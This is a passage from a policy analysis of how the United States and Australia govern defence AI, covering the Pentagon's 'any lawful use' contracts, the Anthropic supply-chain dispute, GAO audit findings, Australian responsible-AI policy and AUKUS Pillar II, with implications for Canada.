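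OpenAI signed a contract that allows "all lawful purposes", but the company maintains that three uses remain off limits: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI explained that it runs the models in the cloud on its own terms, keeps its safety filters, and involves staff with security clearances. The contract also refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so that later changes would not loosen it. Its wording on weapons is narrower than the company's description, since it bars independent control only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limit on autonomous weapons therefore depends largely on the cloud arrangement. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which seems right for a drone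 that has lost its data link but less obviously so for software that directs weapons over a network.

On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". In August, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, from SpaceX's AI business, joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show that the military also wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a request (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

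In March Hegseth responded to Anthropic's refusal by formally declaring Claude a "supply chain risk", a finding that lets the government exclude a product from its systems. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other models.

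The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside a designation made under one procurement law, calling the government's record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld another, made under a broader law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motive did not matter, because the company shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed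 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court was likely to agree. The request was still open in November.

For now, a company that wants classified Pentagon work has a strong reason to accept the clause.

### The office in charge

The CDAO replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022 and at first reported directly to the deputy secretary, the Pentagon's second most senior official. On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The stated purpose was to speed up AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

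Some analysts feared that the move would bury AI in a larger organisation. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting deputy head, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had done the opposite, partly because the CDAO no longer had to run its own business office. Mapes may well be right about delivery, but the move raises a concern about oversight, because the same under secretary is now responsible for both the CDAO's responsible AI staff and the board that can waive the rules they work on.

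In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, and in November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name marks no technical milestone and changes no regulation. But the office redesigned its website, which now lists only two officials, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and intelligence. Canada's AI Centre also tells the public little, although far fewer operations depend on it.

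### What the auditors found

From September 2024 to October 2026, GAO examined how the Pentagon puts responsible AI into practice. It interviewed officials and surveyed ten components, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command, about one AI use each. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses by February 2026, so these ten examples can illustrate problems but not establish how common they are.

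*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorised responsible AI posts by February 2026. The office told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the rest while it restructured. In April, 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete. The council that coordinates responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four components said they had problems during that period that collaboration would have helped with, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council resumed meeting five months before Hegseth's memorandum, so the memorandum cannot have caused the lapse.

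Nine of the ten components surveyed had set up an oversight body or taken steps towards one. But four said no requirements for their chosen system matched the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor that system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Marine Corps said responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems. The Air Force complained that suppliers revealed too little about their models' data and algorithms.

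GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter, with defined roles and a meeting schedule, and address its staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations, including one for a timeline for defining and identifying the AI workforce. As of September 2025, GAO had received no update on that timeline. The British ministry has a similar shortage, but its branches had at least named officers for the job.

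### Money

Hegseth gave no total budget for his strategy. The money comes from existing AI programmes, the One Big Beautiful Bill (the tax and spending law of 2025) and a reserve held back from other budgets. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding, which gives commanders a financial reason to cooperate.

The Pentagon requested US$961.6 billion for fiscal 2026, including US$33.7 billion for science, technology and autonomous systems, according to the technology site WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). These are requests, not amounts that Congress enacted. The US$33.7 billion is 3.5 percent of the total and covers much besides AI, so it is a poor measure of AI spending, but it does give an idea of scale. At about 1.4 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, it is roughly C$47 billion, close to the C$51.7 billion that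 Canada's defence department plans to spend on everything in 2026–27.

### What this means for allies

In 2023 the Pentagon wrote that it "cannot succeed alone". It promised to release more information to allies, to export key technologies and share data so that they could adopt AI quickly, and to make its systems work with theirs. Hegseth covers allies in one sentence of his memorandum, writing that the Pentagon will "leverage the access, capabilities, investments, and insights" of allies for shared objectives. The emphasis has moved from supporting allies to drawing on what they can offer. The rule on open system designs may still help Canada and others, since systems with documented interfaces are easier to connect to.

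Canada wants to give "additional attention" to AI-enabled information from allies, but this will probably become harder. Suppose an American model in NORAD, the joint air defence command, flags a radar track as a probable cruise missile, and a Canadian officer has to decide how to respond. The officer's legal and technical advisers would want to know which model produced the warning, how it was tested and how often it is wrong. If the Pentagon updates its models within 30 days of each release, a Canadian assessment that takes three months could describe a version no longer in use. The waiver board may also have excused the system from some tests. American officers may not know the answers either, given what the Air Force told GAO about its suppliers.

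"Any lawful use" refers to American law, so a use that is lawful for the United States could still break Canada's rule on lethal force. Canada can no longer rely on a supplier's restrictions to prevent this. It could ask for every AI-derived warning to include the model's name, version and test record, but at the latest public count, seven of the ten responsible AI posts were vacant in the American office best placed to help.

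## Australia: several policies in place of one strategy

As of December 2026, Australia had not published a defence AI strategy, although its officials had drafted one. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Supporting decision advantage with the Defence AI Centre*, an account of the centre's first year, lists a Defence AI Strategy among the documents "drafted" so far. The Department of Defence works instead from separate documents on defence policy, data, digital systems, research and responsible AI.

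### Where the direction comes from

The Australian government renews its National Defence Strategy every two years. The 2024 edition made "decision advantage" one of six effects that the armed forces must achieve (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). The Pentagon's 2023 strategy also aims for decision advantage. AI was not yet a national research priority in the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2024), which listed it only under joint work with the United States and the United Kingdom.

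The Defence Data Strategy 2.0, of August 2024, covers the data that AI needs. Its centrepiece is the OneDefence Data Platform, which brings scattered files together behind one interface and was operating by June 2025, according to Janes' *Australia adapts to new defence data strategy*. The platform does not hold intelligence and surveillance data, which AI for finding targets would need most. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Digital Strategy and Roadmap 2025* (2025) sets out three years of work in nine areas of information technology, but the department's summary of it does not mention AI.

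Australian defence policy gave AI a higher priority in 2026. The National Defence Strategy, released in April, made it one of six priorities for defence research, and the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) built on that list in August. Information Age reported that the department wants the forces to be ready to use AI in command and control, in targeting, and against cyber attacks and misinformation. The department plans training, long-term research and "sandboxes" where companies can test products under realistic conditions.

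Australia's published priorities include no counterpart to Canada's 2030 goal, and a company has to read several policies to learn what Australia expects of military AI. But the government revises its defence strategy and ten-year investment plan together every two years, which helps keep AI priorities aligned with the budget, whereas Canada's 2024 strategy has no such cycle.

### From an ethics method to a policy

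Australian research on responsible military AI began before there was a policy on it. In 2021 the department's research arm published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a report that grew out of a 2019 workshop and was not official policy. It grouped the ethical questions under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. It also gave project teams a checklist, a risk matrix and, for riskier projects, a more formal assurance plan.

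Official policy came five years later, in the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025). It is dated 2025, but the department released it in March 2026, as Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) reported. Like the 2021 report, the policy addresses accountability, traceability and law, but the department credits civilian sources for its principles and does not list the 2021 report among related documents. The policy also has no equivalent of the checklist or the risk matrix.

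The Australian Department of Defence requires AI use to be lawful and to follow five principles: individual accountability, consideration of the effects on people, explainability, reliability and security, and the reduction of unintended bias and harm. It also requires controls such as testing, training and reviews after incidents to be proportionate to the risk.

These rules cover all kinds of AI, including the most advanced general models, from research to decommissioning. They bind the department, two of its intelligence agencies, the armed forces and the Australian Submarine Agency. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security, has its own ethics framework.

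At each stage of a system's life, one Accountable Officer answers for it. Suppose a procurement official buys software that spots mines in sonar images and then hands it to the navy. The official must document the software's risks, limits and controls, and explain them to the naval officer who takes over. The naval officer becomes accountable for the software in service, but the official still answers for the decision to buy it.

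The Accountable Officer also makes sure that the degree of human control is appropriate. This can range from a human in the loop to machines teamed with other machines, and the policy sets no minimum level of human control for lethal force. On this point, Australia's approach is closer to the British requirement for "context-appropriate" human involvement than to Canada's stricter rule.

### How a weapons review works

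International law sets a firmer requirement for weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Australian staff must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether a review is necessary and at which stages. Any review must come before the forces use the weapon, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026).

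Reviewers assessing a small attack drone with software that recognises armoured vehicles would ask whether any treaty bans such a weapon outright, and whether its operators could direct it at military targets and keep it away from civilians. They might approve it for open desert but not for towns. If the supplier later retrains the software, the drone may recognise different things, and the earlier review's conclusions may no longer hold. The policy provides for reviews throughout a weapon's life "as required", but it does not specify how large a change would call for a new one.

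Canada and the United Kingdom are also parties to the protocol and have the same duty. The United States is not a party, but it reviews new weapons under its own rules.

A review can establish that a weapon could be used lawfully, but not whether a particular attack is lawful. An essay in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a fictional commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike alongside a partner's forces. The commander asks a legal officer whether "their standard or ours" applies, then improvises a question for the partner's intelligence officer. The strike goes well, but only by luck, because nobody had written the doctrine for such a situation.

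### Too thin, or too strict?

The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) described the policy as more like "a statement of intent". It found little detail on how the army, navy and air force would carry out the requirements, how military AI would be tested, or how compliance, monitoring, resourcing and reporting would work. Most of this criticism is fair. The Australian policy has no risk ratings, for example, whereas Britain's JSP 936 specifies who must approve a severe risk.

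In the policy, the department committed to strengthening its existing controls or creating new ones as needed. It has also made some practical tools, which the Australian Public Service Commission lists as an AI register, a playbook, a profile of AI standards, and training for users and accountable officers. These may fill part of the gap, but the register and training are not a substitute for monitoring.

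Others worry that the policy may be too demanding. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* praised the policy's risk-based approach and inclusion of frontier models, but doubted that its traceability rules would work in practice for electronic warfare (EW). Software that jams or evades radar may have to adapt within moments to signals it has never encountered, which leaves little time to record or explain each choice.

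### The Defence AI Centre

Canada's 2024 strategy dates Australia's Defence AI Centre to 2018, which cannot be right for the present centre. According to the Australian Public Service Commission, the department established it in July 2024, while iTnews' *Defence's AI Centre hunts value in 1 billion unstructured documents* puts the date at the end of that year. The centre sits in the department's data division, which did not exist in 2018. iTnews' *Defence to create data division, appoint data integration chief* reported that the department announced the division in its first data strategy, which covered 2021 to 2023. Canada may have been counting an earlier effort. July 2024 is the better date, and it means the Australian and Canadian centres opened within months of each other.

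The centre develops ways to check that staff comply with AI policy, trains them, and connects projects across the organisation. Under its "hub and spoke" model, the branches build and run their own AI and the centre coordinates. A Defence Data and Artificial Intelligence Board oversees the centre, which had a dozen full-time employees in 2025, iTnews reported. They had to deal with about a billion unstructured documents, such as plans, directives and records of discussion, which do not fit neatly into a database. About two million more were added each week. AI that could search these documents might, for example, find out whether an earlier project had the same engineering fault as a current one.

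Some divisions had barely started with AI, while Paul Robards, the chief data integration officer, said others were "doing some fantastic things". He acknowledged that the department still had to work out who was responsible for AI inside military platforms. Canada's centre has a similar remit, and its progress has also been uneven.

Turillazzi, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, proposed stricter conditions for higher-risk AI. Units would have to meet set standards for using the OneDefence platform before deploying higher-risk AI. Tools that support planning or targeting would have a "slow mode" for crises, which would require stronger evidence and show uncertainty more clearly. The platform standards would help with inconsistent data, but for targeting they would also need to cover data outside the platform, which excludes surveillance data.

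### Money

The Australian government budgeted about A$59 billion for defence in 2025–26. Nobody outside the defence department can tell how much of that went to AI because, as Turillazzi explained, AI largely draws on the same funds as networks, data infrastructure and command systems.

The Australian Department of Defence plans to invest about A$425 billion in military capability over the decade to 2035–36. It allots 3 percent to data and information technology across the organisation and another 3 percent to command and control in the field, or roughly A$13 billion each. Neither figure is a good estimate of AI spending, because both include cables, computers and software unrelated to AI and leave out the AI inside drones and submarines, which the department counts under other headings.

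Australia has published no equivalent to Britain's £200 million for AI capabilities. Its Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA), which turns new technology into prototypes, will receive up to A$4.3 billion over the decade. One ASCA programme has put more than A$125 million into research on decision advantage, information warfare and quantum technology, but only part of that money is for AI. The programme received 123 proposals and signed 14 contracts in areas including machine reasoning, automated data integration and AI.

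### What AUKUS Pillar II has tested

Australia cooperates most closely on military AI through AUKUS, its 2021 security pact with the United Kingdom and the United States. Pillar I will give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers AI and autonomy, undersea warfare, hypersonic weapons, electronic warfare, quantum technologies and cyber.

The clearest AI result has come from submarine hunting. Aircraft drop sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines, and crews must pick out a faint signal from heavy noise. At an exercise in July 2025, the AUKUS partners used AI to help process this data aboard an Australian P-8 patrol aircraft for the first time, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026). By April 2026, the department described such algorithms as in operational use on data from all three countries' sonobuoys.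 It has not published figures for detections or false alarms.

The partners also put jointly developed AI models on robotic systems to show how the systems could disrupt an amphibious landing. In 2025, air and ground systems carrying AUKUS models conducted surveillance missions and simulated strikes, always with a human in the loop. The trials therefore met Canada's standard, which Australian policy does not require.

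On 30 May 2026 the AUKUS defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project", which will develop equipment for uncrewed underwater vehicles, with deliveries from 2027 (Australian Submarine Agency, *AUKUS Defence Ministers' meeting held in Singapore*, 2026). The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* describes the equipment as AI-enabled and warns that the partners certify autonomous systems differently. A system certified in one country may therefore fail certification in another.

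John Healey, then British defence secretary, admitted that AUKUS had "talked too much and delivered too little" (quoted in Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project*). David Nockels, who leads Pillar II in the Australian department, rejected the charge that it had delivered nothing and pointed out that much of the work is classified. In ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), Bryce Barros argued that the partners should measure success by performance against agreed military needs and by how quickly equipment enters service. By that standard the sonobuoy software looks like a success, but most of the other public examples are still demonstrations.

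### Canada outside the pact

Canada has been interested in Pillar II since at least 2023, when its defence minister, Anita Anand, named AI and quantum computing as areas for closer cooperation (Reuters' *Canada wants more cooperation with AUKUS allies on advanced technologies*). In September 2024 the partners were consulting Canada, New Zealand and South Korea, and aimed to add countries one project at a time (DefenseScoop's *AUKUS eyes opportunities for expansion*). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, backed Canada's bid in June 2025 (Stratfor's *Australia, Canada*, 2025). The ministers named no new partners in May 2026, and by December there had been no public announcement that Canada had joined.

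There is a case for keeping the group small. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission* called the invitation to other countries premature because the three partners already struggled with funding and security classification. Japan has still worked with them on underwater communications, so outsiders can take part in single projects without joining the group.

By staying outside, Canada misses the shared algorithms and regular exercises, and has no say in how the partners test their systems. It is also excluded from their trade arrangement, which lets approved companies and universities in the three countries exchange most military technology without permits. The Australian Department of Defence reported that about 620 Australian organisations have registered for the arrangement and that it has covered more than A$460 million of Australian exports. Canada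 loses less in trade with the United States, where it has long had its own exemption from many export licences.

One witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee doubted that Canada needed AUKUS for AI, because it already discusses the subject with the Five Eyes and at the international summits on military AI (openparliament.ca). Defence scientists from the Five Eyes countries also do joint research through a separate body, the Technical Cooperation Program, and NATO offers common standards and investment. Canada is putting more than C$100 million into the alliance's innovation fund, which backs AI companies among others and gives Canadian firms access to over €1 billion of capital, according to the Canadian Department of National Defence's *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund* (2026).

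Canada is also seeking closer military ties with Britain. In July 2026 it became an observer in the combat aircraft programme that Britain runs with Italy and Japan (Canadian Department of National Defence, *QUADRILATERAL Joint Statement on Canada becoming an Observer to GCAP*, 2026). Its application to join the British-led Joint Expeditionary Force was still undecided in November (Allison, *Canada's bid to join JEF still under consideration*, 2026).

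These arrangements are useful for talking, research and finance, but none automatically gives Canada the software that AUKUS has put into service. Canada has ordered at least 14 P-8s, the aircraft on which the partners tested their submarine-hunting AI. To give its crews the same help, Canada will have to negotiate access with the three governments, buy comparable software, or develop its own.
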